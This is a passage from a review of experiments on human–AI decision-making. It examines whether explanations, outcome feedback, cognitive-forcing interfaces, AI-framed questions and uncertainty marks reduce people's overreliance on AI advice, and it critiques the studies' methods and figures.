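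Berger and colleagues checked for such influences by adding to their analysis, one at a time, the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and the direction of the results never changed. With only five papers, this check can't rule out a combination of influences, or one that nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. In the May preprint, they concluded that explanations improved joint performance "only" when people could learn from feedback, but in the article published in September they softened "only" to "mainly".

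*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) varied both explanations and feedback, but it appeared too late for Vaccaro and colleagues to include. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They saw each couple's ages, races and shared interests, and how the two had rated each other. They gave a probability for each of 12 couples, the first two of which were practice. They then went through the same couples again with predictions from an AI that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their own.

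One group saw no explanation. A second saw a bar chart, made with SHAP, of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, and a third saw one, made with LIME, of the factors that most influenced its prediction for that couple. In each group, after each revised prediction, some participants learned whether the couple had matched. Ahn and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 800 people and then with 711. They measured reliance by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's prediction as a share of the initial distance from it.

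Feedback increased people's reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four increases from explanations were smaller, about 0.09 to 0.15, and only one was statistically significant. That result depended on how the researchers handled cases where people's initial answers were already close to the AI's prediction. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. Most importantly for Berger and colleagues' idea, feedback did not measurably change the effect of explanations on reliance or accuracy. With more than 1,500 participants, a large change would probably have shown up.

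Feedback did little to improve accuracy either. It reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, where the difference could be due to chance. One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. They went past the AI's prediction 21% of the time with feedback and 8% without it, for instance by moving from 50% to 90% when the AI predicted 70%. They also moved away from the AI's prediction more often, 7% of the time instead of 3%. Going slightly past the prediction did no harm on average, but going far past it did. Ahn and colleagues also found that people who had just trusted a prediction that was worse than their own first guess trusted the AI less on later couples and often went against it, even though one bad prediction is weak evidence about the next.

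These experiments count against the idea that people will learn to use explanations as soon as someone tells them the answers. They are a less decisive test of whether people can learn to use them at all. Ten scored couples give people very little to learn from, and whether two strangers want a second date depends on much that neither the participants nor the AI could see. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when outcomes are noisy. A fairer test would give people hundreds of cases and explanations that look different when the AI is wrong.

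### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people, which limits the evidence that meta-analyses can pool. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The titles or abstracts of 253 mentioned a term such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers read these 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people. They had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

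The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Haag's narrower search found 235 articles that reported an experiment with one of three types of explanation and measured people's performance, nearly twice as many as the 128. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, only 7% of papers would contain one.

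Many of the tests in the 128 papers were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. The tests in Haag's search were more demanding because they all measured performance. But 82 of the 235 articles had no suitable control group, so they could not show whether people would have done just as well without the explanation.

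## Why explanations persuade, and when they help people catch errors

Comparing people who receive an explanation with people who receive none can't show whether they responded to its content or merely to being given one. Researchers also need a third group that receives an explanation containing no useful information. If people respond to that explanation, then giving reasons can make a wrong answer as persuasive as a right one.

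### Explanations without content

Such experiments are modeled on one done at a library copying machine in 1978. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, describe how Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people who were about to use the machine to let someone else go first. When that person had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

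Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third read how the app calculated calories and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was.

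| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were tiny, and every participant had a background in IT. The supposedly empty explanation also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have swayed them more than the appearance of a reason.

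Other experiments suggest that people do notice what an explanation contains. The nearly empty explanations that Jacobs and colleagues gave to clinicians did not make them follow the advice more and, if anything, had slightly the opposite effect. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Whether the explanations made sense affected people's opinion of the classifier regardless of how accurate it had been. People may therefore judge a system by how plausible its reasons seem, which is a poor guide when the system can give plausible reasons for wrong answers.

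### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong answers because checking them is not worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice between engaging with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer, and accepting the answer without doing either. In their account, people weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain, though not necessarily consciously.

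Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its user earns 50 cents for each correct answer. If she accepts every answer, she earns an average of 40 cents per question with no effort. If she checks every answer and corrects every mistake, she earns 50 cents, so checking is worthwhile only if the extra 10 cents justifies the effort. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, checking earns her only an extra fifth of a cent, and it would be sensible not to bother.

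On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations in earlier experiments rarely made checking that much easier. For instance, if an AI lists the ingredients of a meal in a photograph, guessing the calories in each one and adding them up takes about as much effort as guessing the calories in the whole meal from the photograph.

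They tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot studies. Its explanation was a line showing the route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so checking the line would always reveal the mistake. The first four studies measured how often people accepted wrong answers.

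| What changed | Size of maze | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route added to the AI's answer | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added to the AI's answer | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Highlighted route added to the AI's answer | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Route highlighted instead of described in words | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Bonus for a correct answer raised from 1 cent to 50 cents | 50 × 50 | Fell |

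In the largest mazes, highlighted routes also made people's final answers more accurate. The AI was usually right, so just trusting all its answers less would have made people less accurate. The explanations must therefore have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The written descriptions, such as "left, up, right", gave the same route as the highlighting but took more work to follow. People who read them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, which is further evidence that not every explanation makes people more trusting. In a small extra test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

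The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose whether to solve mazes with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, worth at most 10 cents, or with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which the two options seemed equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted routes in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

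Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance, which makes their results more convincing. Their prediction that highlighted routes would reduce overreliance in the 25 × 25 mazes failed, and they suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. They similarly suggest that Bansal and colleagues got their results because the reviews were too easy to need explanations and the explanations of the law-school questions were too hard to follow. Unless researchers measure beforehand how much effort the task and the explanations take, they can account for almost any disappointing result by saying that the task was too easy or the explanations too hard.

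High stakes may not be enough to make people check explanations either. The account predicts that people check more when a mistake matters more, but they also need time to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

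People who think they understand a system have little reason to check it. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people rate their understanding of everyday devices highly, then lower their ratings after trying to explain how the devices work. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same pattern with AI. They gave people without technical training SHAP explanations for a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 crowdworkers online. Participants tried to work out the model's general behavior from individual predictions, and felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

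*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations reveal something a system can't do. The system answered questions about pictures and gave its reasons in words. The researchers sometimes removed the colour from the pictures it received, while participants still saw them in full colour. Participants then judged the system's abilities, such as recognising colours. Even in this simple case, they had difficulty using the explanations to understand the system accurately.

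*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that the illusion also affects whether people read explanations at all. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because she feels she knows how it thinks, even though her impression comes from superficial patterns.

These studies give stronger evidence that people overestimate their understanding than that this causes overreliance. The illusion also can't explain all overreliance. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people who saw the clear two-feature model understood it well enough to predict its estimates, yet they were worse at correcting one of its large mistakes. They didn't use what they knew about the model to check whether its price made sense.

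### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations lead to complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, only as far as they let the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which adding explanations to a confidence score did not improve performance.

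Mazes illustrate this thesis well. Working out whether a maze has any way through may mean exploring many dead ends, but if the AI answers "yes" and draws a route, the user only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. The user can accept every sound route and work through only the mazes where the route fails, so she can gain from an AI that is less accurate than she is.

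Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise is real, and it may well have led the AI to its answer. But the reviewer then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To discover this, the user has to read the whole review, as she would have done without the explanation.

Highlighted text can work well for other questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, they can verify the answer at a glance. But drawing a route doesn't help with every question about a maze. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

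They classified 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, all of which also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already known and had no separate measure of verifiability. Some of their classifications are debatable. They put the written arguments about law-school logic questions in the "no" group, although a careful reader can prove the answers to logic questions. They also put two studies of questions about long texts in different groups, apparently because people could interact with the explanations in only one of the studies. A stronger test would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiments.

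### Cases that test the thesis

In the maze experiments, people could check a highlighted route in a small maze and a written route in a large one, but neither reduced overreliance. To do that, an explanation has to make checking easier than the alternatives, not just possible. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree. They expect that highlighting only 90% of a route would still help, because it would save most of the work.

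*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a related idea with 474 people, who looked for shortest paths through networks or corrected errors in texts. They saw the AI's suggestions with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The paper concludes that partial explanations can be valuable where reducing overreliance is critical. Unlike Fok and Weld, it treats the missing part as a way to make people think.

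Explanations can also help people who can't verify the answer. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, people couldn't determine how much fat a meal contained from either photographs of similar plates or lists of ingredients, but they corrected more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. An explanation can also expose an obvious flaw, for example if a lung cancer classifier highlights a mark outside the lung.

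Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes help by exposing flaws, but they expect this to be rare. An AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as it did with the film review, so users get no warning. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and users may then reject the answer. The bad reason can also do harm when users accept the answer. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that incorrect explanations attached to correct advice led people to adopt flawed ways of reasoning, which left them with a weaker understanding of how to do the task even after they stopped working with the AI.

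The thesis also sets a high standard, that a person and an AI together must do better than either alone. Someone can catch every AI error and still gain little. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let users tell when it is wrong. A user who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%), and one who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. The gains are small because the AI is usually wrong, and users must then find the right answer themselves.

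Many real decisions also depend on events that nobody can verify in advance. Two loan applicants with identical records will get the same prediction, but one may repay while the other defaults. Fok and Weld object to calling it appropriate to follow the AI in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would judge reliance by whether the user went with whoever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI. This is a fair criticism of judging single decisions by their outcomes, but it matters less when researchers compare groups over many similar cases, because luck limits people's accuracy both with and without explanations.

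### Explaining a model's limitations

When users can't verify an answer, it may help to tell them where the AI tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a saliency map and a reliability score that reflected how familiar the image was to the model. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared both with the AI's actual performance.

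The groups received different introductions to the system. One group saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Another group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's output a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

The examples made little difference. Learning about the limitation did not consistently change how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance, compared with the group that saw no examples. The difference was significant on three of six performance measures for trust and on four of six for estimated accuracy. The match also did not improve over the 15 cases.

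Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. In the trust ratings themselves, the difference was small. The set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for 5.4%. The difference was larger in how well trust matched the AI's performance, where the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation and the introduction for about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between the sets, so the match would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings.

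A general warning could bring people's average trust closer to the AI's average accuracy without helping them tell which predictions are wrong. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, the red message about unusual apartments was more specific, and it improved people's estimates.

In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result for people managing a process that keeps changing. Berger and colleagues expect this kind of guidance to be most useful when people and AI are good at different cases. That probably wasn't the case for the skin lesions, where lay people had little expertise to rely on when they doubted the AI.

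### Explaining what people don't already know

An explanation could also concentrate on what the AI can add to a person's own judgement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of such information as

value of V = R(D, V) − R(D)

D is the person's own decision, V is the new information, and R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows only what is in the brackets. If V is worth little, either it is irrelevant or the person's decisions already reflect it.

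Suppose a person loses 100 points if she gets wet and 50 if she carries an umbrella on a dry day. On days when she decides to leave her umbrella at home, it rains 20% of the time. Leaving it at home is the best choice given what she knows, and she loses an average of 20 points. Now suppose a forecast divides these days into two equal groups, one with no chance of rain and one with a 40% chance. She should take the umbrella on the second group of days, for an average loss of 30 points. Her average loss over both groups falls to 15 points, so the forecast saves her an average of 5 points on these days.

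Guo and colleagues applied this measure to an earlier experiment on spotting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's decisions contained about 15% when they worked alone and only 30% when they had the AI's help, so they left much of the AI's information unused. Guo and colleagues also found that people were underusing one clue, a flickering face, which a designer could tell them to look for.

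The researchers then built the measure into an explanation and tested it on house prices in Ames, Iowa, with 421 people. Participants estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's help. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both AIs were about equally accurate.

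Participants saw either no explanation, SHAP values, or SHAP values with highlighting on the features that gave the AI useful information missing from people's own estimates. With the AI that used all six features, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, about the same with SHAP values (5.88), and about one point more with the highlighting (6.94). With the other AI, which had less to add, error fell by 5.31 points with the highlighting, less than that AI's average of 5.96 across all three conditions.

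This result also counts against a strict reading of Fok and Weld's thesis, because the highlighting helped even though nobody could use it to verify a price. But Guo and colleagues measured improvement over people's first guesses, which is an easier standard than beating the AI. They also created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Highlighting information available to the AI but not to the user may just lead people to follow the AI more closely, and average error doesn't measure whether they also learned when not to follow it.

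## Interfaces that make users think before they accept an answer

An explanation can help only people who examine it, and many don't. Some researchers have therefore changed what users have to do rather than what the explanation contains. Their interfaces hold back the AI's answer, turn an explanation into a question, or prompt users to look for weaknesses before they go on.

Any obstacle between people and an AI's answers is likely to make people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. A design that does only this reduces overreliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A design also has to be worth the time it takes, which adds up for someone who makes hundreds of decisions a week.

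### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors often misdiagnose patients because they jump to a conclusion, even though they know enough to get it right. Hospitals have responded with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and instructions to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each recommendation and instead act on a general impression of how good the AI is.

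Participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI recommended replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else. Participants could notice this error if they looked carefully at the photograph.

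The researchers tested three forms of cognitive forcing.

| Design | What the user did | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | Clicked a button to see the AI's advice | People may study advice they have asked for |
| Update | Answered alone, then saw the advice and could change the answer | People may wonder why the AI disagrees |
| Wait | Waited 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image | People may form their own idea in the meantime |

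They compared these designs with two ordinary ones that showed the advice and its explanation immediately, and with a group that had no AI. The analysis covered 199 crowdworkers. Each tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, three of which came with wrong advice.

The clearest results concern the first half of the task, finding the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
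|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI, and their accuracy across all questions hardly changed. On the complete task, which required choosing both ingredients correctly, people scored 35% with the ordinary designs and 33% with cognitive forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

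Since the AI was right on nine of the 12 questions, we can estimate from these figures that people accepted its right answers about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with cognitive forcing. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points for wrong answers but by only about 5 for right ones. Cognitive forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5), as well as more reluctant to accept either.

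Accuracy rose by 19 points on the three questions the AI got wrong and fell by about 5 points on the nine it got right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed the same. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, cognitive forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a more reliable AI, it would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

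The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports cognitive forcing in general but gives designers no good reason to choose a delay over a button.

### Lower ratings and unequal benefits

Companies would have little reason to adopt the designs that reduce overreliance the most if users disliked them, and the evidence on whether users do is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave these designs the worst ratings. On a five-point scale, participants rated cognitive forcing as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 versus 2.64), but they found the task no more difficult. Their ratings of trust (3.72 versus 3.91) and of wanting to use the system often (3.62 versus 3.78) did not differ significantly.

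The claim of a trade-off rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. But more trusting people would probably accept more wrong advice with any design, so the correlations don't show that an interface has to be unpopular to reduce overreliance.

The researchers also asked whether everyone benefited equally. They measured participants' need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and split them at the median.

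| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: ordinary designs | High: cognitive forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary designs | Low: cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it on the main source of carbohydrates | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the main source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Completed the whole task correctly | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helped people who enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between them and others. The figures offer limited support for this. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the main source of carbohydrates. Overreliance fell significantly only in the group that enjoys thinking, but that group had also overrelied much more to begin with. A significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the groups responded differently.

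People who enjoy effortful thinking trusted the cognitive forcing designs less than the ordinary ones and were less keen to use them. Ratings from people who don't enjoy it did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs may suit this second group, since they need more of a push and seem to tolerate it.

The experiment did not measure how long people took to decide, but a 30-second delay would add 50 minutes to 100 decisions. Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would avoid most of the added time, but the system would need to predict when its users are about to make a mistake.

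### Turning an explanation into a question

A system can also leave the conclusion to its users by asking them questions, a method called AI-framed questioning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, where 204 people judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces one of the statements. The statement claimed that government action cannot achieve equality of opportunity, and gave as evidence a 2010 British equality bill that was later repealed. The flaw is that it draws a conclusion about all government action from a single bill. The table shows how a system could point this out with an explanation or a question. The explanation is invented, and the question paraphrases the one used in the experiment.

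| Form | Feedback to the user |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The argument is invalid because one failed bill doesn't show that every other government action would fail. |
| Question | If one British bill failed to bring about equality of opportunity, must every other government action fail too? |

Someone who reads an explanation can accept its verdict without thinking about the argument, but to answer a question she has to compare the evidence with the conclusion herself. Participants who received questions recognised logically flawed statements significantly better than those who received explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, lists 210 participants and reports that questions also made people more inclined to check other sources. Checking takes time, but it is a good habit when the answer matters.

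The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether questions protect people from an AI that makes mistakes. Microsoft nevertheless says AI-framed questioning could foster appropriate reliance by reducing overreliance. It also warns that such techniques can backfire, and tells designers to test them with the system's intended users.

When the AI is wrong, its questions could help or mislead users. If it mistakes a valid argument for an invalid one and asks whether the conclusion follows, a user who works through the argument may answer "yes" and avoid the mistake, whereas an explanation might have persuaded her that the argument was invalid. But the question about the British bill strongly suggests the answer "no", and a question like that about a valid argument could make her doubt it for no good reason. She might then believe the mistake more firmly because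 she thinks she reached that conclusion herself.

Interpreting the improvement in spotting flawed statements also requires knowing how people did on valid ones, because someone who became suspicious of every argument would catch more flawed statements without being any better at logic. A stronger test would include valid arguments and wrong feedback, and measure whether people could tell when the AI's question raised a real problem.

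### Socratic questions for clinicians

A reader can judge the argument about the British bill from its words alone, but a doctor choosing a treatment also has to consider facts that the AI may not have. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) proposes ten types of question for such decisions. The questions draw on Socratic questioning, a teaching method that uses a series of questions to expose assumptions and gaps in a person's thinking.

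Fischer and colleagues also draw on an existing bank of questions that people ask about AI systems. Designers normally use the bank to choose an explanation method that answers a user's question, such as why the system made a prediction. Fischer and colleagues instead start with the output of an explanation method and turn it into a question for the user. For example, if SHAP scores show that a patient's age contributed most to a recommendation of surgery, the system could ask the doctor how relevant age is for this patient.

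The following questions, adapted from cases that Fischer and colleagues discuss, illustrate six of the ten types.

| Subject | Question for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | The record mentions an earlier back operation. When was it, and on which part of the spine? |
| Training data | The system learned about heart disease mostly from men. How well does that fit this patient, who is a woman? |
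| Step from data to recommendation | Does this diagnosis follow from this symptom? |
| Alternatives | Could treatment without surgery relieve this patient's back pain? |
| Patient's preferences | Would the patient rather avoid a long stay in hospital? |
| Behaviour of the model | The model's advice changes at the age of 50. Should it matter that this patient is 48? |

The other four types concern the relevance of particular data, the doctor's own assumptions, the consequences of the decision, and changes that might make a good outcome more likely.

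Some of these questions are promising in principle because they go beyond what an explanation of the model could cover. A feature attribution can describe only the influence of data the model received, but a question about the patient's wishes brings in information that may not be in that data.

So far, the taxonomy has had little testing. Fischer and colleagues showed it to an orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher, who thought such questions could help doctors reconsider their first assumptions. The team also discussed it with three education researchers and presented sample questions for teachers to a research group of 12, to find out whether it would suit other fields. The reactions were positive, although one researcher said the questions were very similar to ones teachers already ask themselves. Nobody used the questions to make decisions, so their effect on accuracy and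 overreliance is unknown.

Fischer and colleagues argue that the questions are likely to help because studies have found that Socratic questioning improves students' critical thinking, including in healthcare training. But a doctor judging a recommendation while patients wait is in a different position from a student learning to reason over several weeks. Fischer and colleagues accept that the questions could interrupt work and add mental effort, some of which they consider unavoidable. They also warn that a question can lead a doctor towards a bad decision, and advise against using language models to write the questions because the results might be irrelevant or unreliable.

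In a related experiment, as Fischer and colleagues describe it, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) gave physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis and left them to weigh it. This did little to improve their diagnostic accuracy, but the physicians valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions. The added confidence is a reason for caution, because it could make doctors less willing to reconsider diagnoses that are little more likely to be right.

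### Challenging an AI's plan

Fischer and colleagues report that other researchers have proposed that AI should challenge its users. One of them is Sarkar, who disputes that language models can explain themselves. A system might, for instance, play devil's advocate by raising objections to a decision. Studies of human groups have found that a devil's advocate can improve decisions. But an AI's objections can be as mistaken as its answers, so users would have to judge those too.

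Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a milder approach, in which the system asks users to find the weaknesses themselves. They applied it to plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show before carrying out a task. Users can check a plan to see whether the AI has understood what they want, but they can also accept it without much thought.

In the main experiment, 214 people in the UK and the US reviewed five pieces of writing by a language model, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. The review had five stages:

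1. Read the task and the source material, and click a button for the AI's help.
2. Read the AI's plan and the draft based on it.
3. Rate how ready the plan and draft are for use.
4. Respond to prompts about the plan.
5. Rate them again and write feedback on any problems.

Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. One plan had a wrong step, one left out a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. Participants overrelied on the AI if their feedback missed the error, and underrelied on it if they rejected work that had no errors.

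The groups differed only in the fourth stage. People who received assumption prompts picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. People who received "what if" prompts picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Another group answered both kinds of prompt, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

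Overreliance was lowest with assumption prompts and highest with "what if" prompts, a statistically significant difference. The difference between assumption prompts and no prompts was not significant, so the result does not establish whether adding assumption prompts reduces overreliance.

Underreliance was also lowest with assumption prompts, although none of the differences between groups was significant. If a larger experiment confirmed both results, they would be good evidence that the prompts improve people's judgement, because a prompt that only made people more critical would lead them to reject more sound work.

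However, the paper's accuracy results conflict. In the main comparison, people given assumption prompts gave correct feedback most often. In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they were the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for people given no prompts and 58% for those given "what if" prompts. Random assignment should have made the groups roughly similar, so an adjustment would be unlikely to turn the best group into the worst. The two analyses also disagree about whether people were more accurate when a plan contained an error. An accidental swap of right and wrong feedback in the second analysis could explain both reversals, but the paper does not report one. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the contradiction, the case for assumption prompts is tentative.

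The comparison is also uneven. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the assumption prompts separately for each step of each plan and included possible assumptions for people to choose from, while the "what if" prompts used a standard template. People with assumption prompts may have done better because the options drew their attention to particular details, not because thinking about assumptions is more useful than thinking about alternatives.

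People's helpfulness ratings for "what if" prompts and assumption prompts did not differ significantly, although Ghosh and colleagues say that people found the "what if" prompts more helpful despite their working less well. People rated the two prompts together highest, but the group given both did not show significantly less overreliance than any other group. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried the prompts one at a time, six preferred assumption prompts, four preferred "what if" prompts and one preferred neither.

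The interviews suggest how the prompts can help. Some people had gone straight to the draft and read the plan properly only when a prompt required it. Others went back to source material they had skipped. One person who had been unsure how to start checking a draft realised that a step in the plan assumed information missing from the source material. However, one interviewee said the "what if" prompts interrupted their thinking.

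The prompts did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. People rated assumption prompts as less mentally demanding than both types of prompt together. But even an easy prompt takes time to answer, including when nothing is wrong with the plan.

### Warnings and marks of uncertainty

Marking only the doubtful answers would take less of people's time. One of the ordinary designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure of its advice. People did not do significantly better with this design than with the one that never mentioned confidence.

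In other experiments, people have responded to an AI's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants checked factual claims with a language model's help and followed its advice more when its certainty was high. The researchers had expected explanations of the uncertainty to help people decide when to agree with the AI. Participants rated these explanations as more helpful than no explanation, but their comments were mixed, and the different types of explanation did not have the different effects the researchers had predicted.

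Marking answers as uncertain helps people judge them only if the marked answers are wrong more often than the others. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. A user rejects every marked answer and accepts the rest.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks mostly on wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Marks placed at random | 4 | 16 | 16 |

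Without any marks, she would have accepted all 20 wrong answers, so both kinds of mark reduce her overreliance. But random marks make her reject four right answers for every wrong one, because the AI produces them in that proportion. Both kinds of mark would look successful in a study that measured only overreliance.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness as random marks. A specific warning, such as the red message about unusual apartments, can work better, but the designer has to know in advance what kind of case the AI handles badly.

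### Lasting skill and users who give up

Most of these experiments measured decisions people made while using the interface. A design could also teach people to check answers themselves, which would help them when they use a different system. Churina and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing three versions of Althea, a fact-checking system, with 642 people. One version guided people through the reasoning, another gave them a summary with a verdict, and the third gave them advice on how to search but no help from an algorithm.

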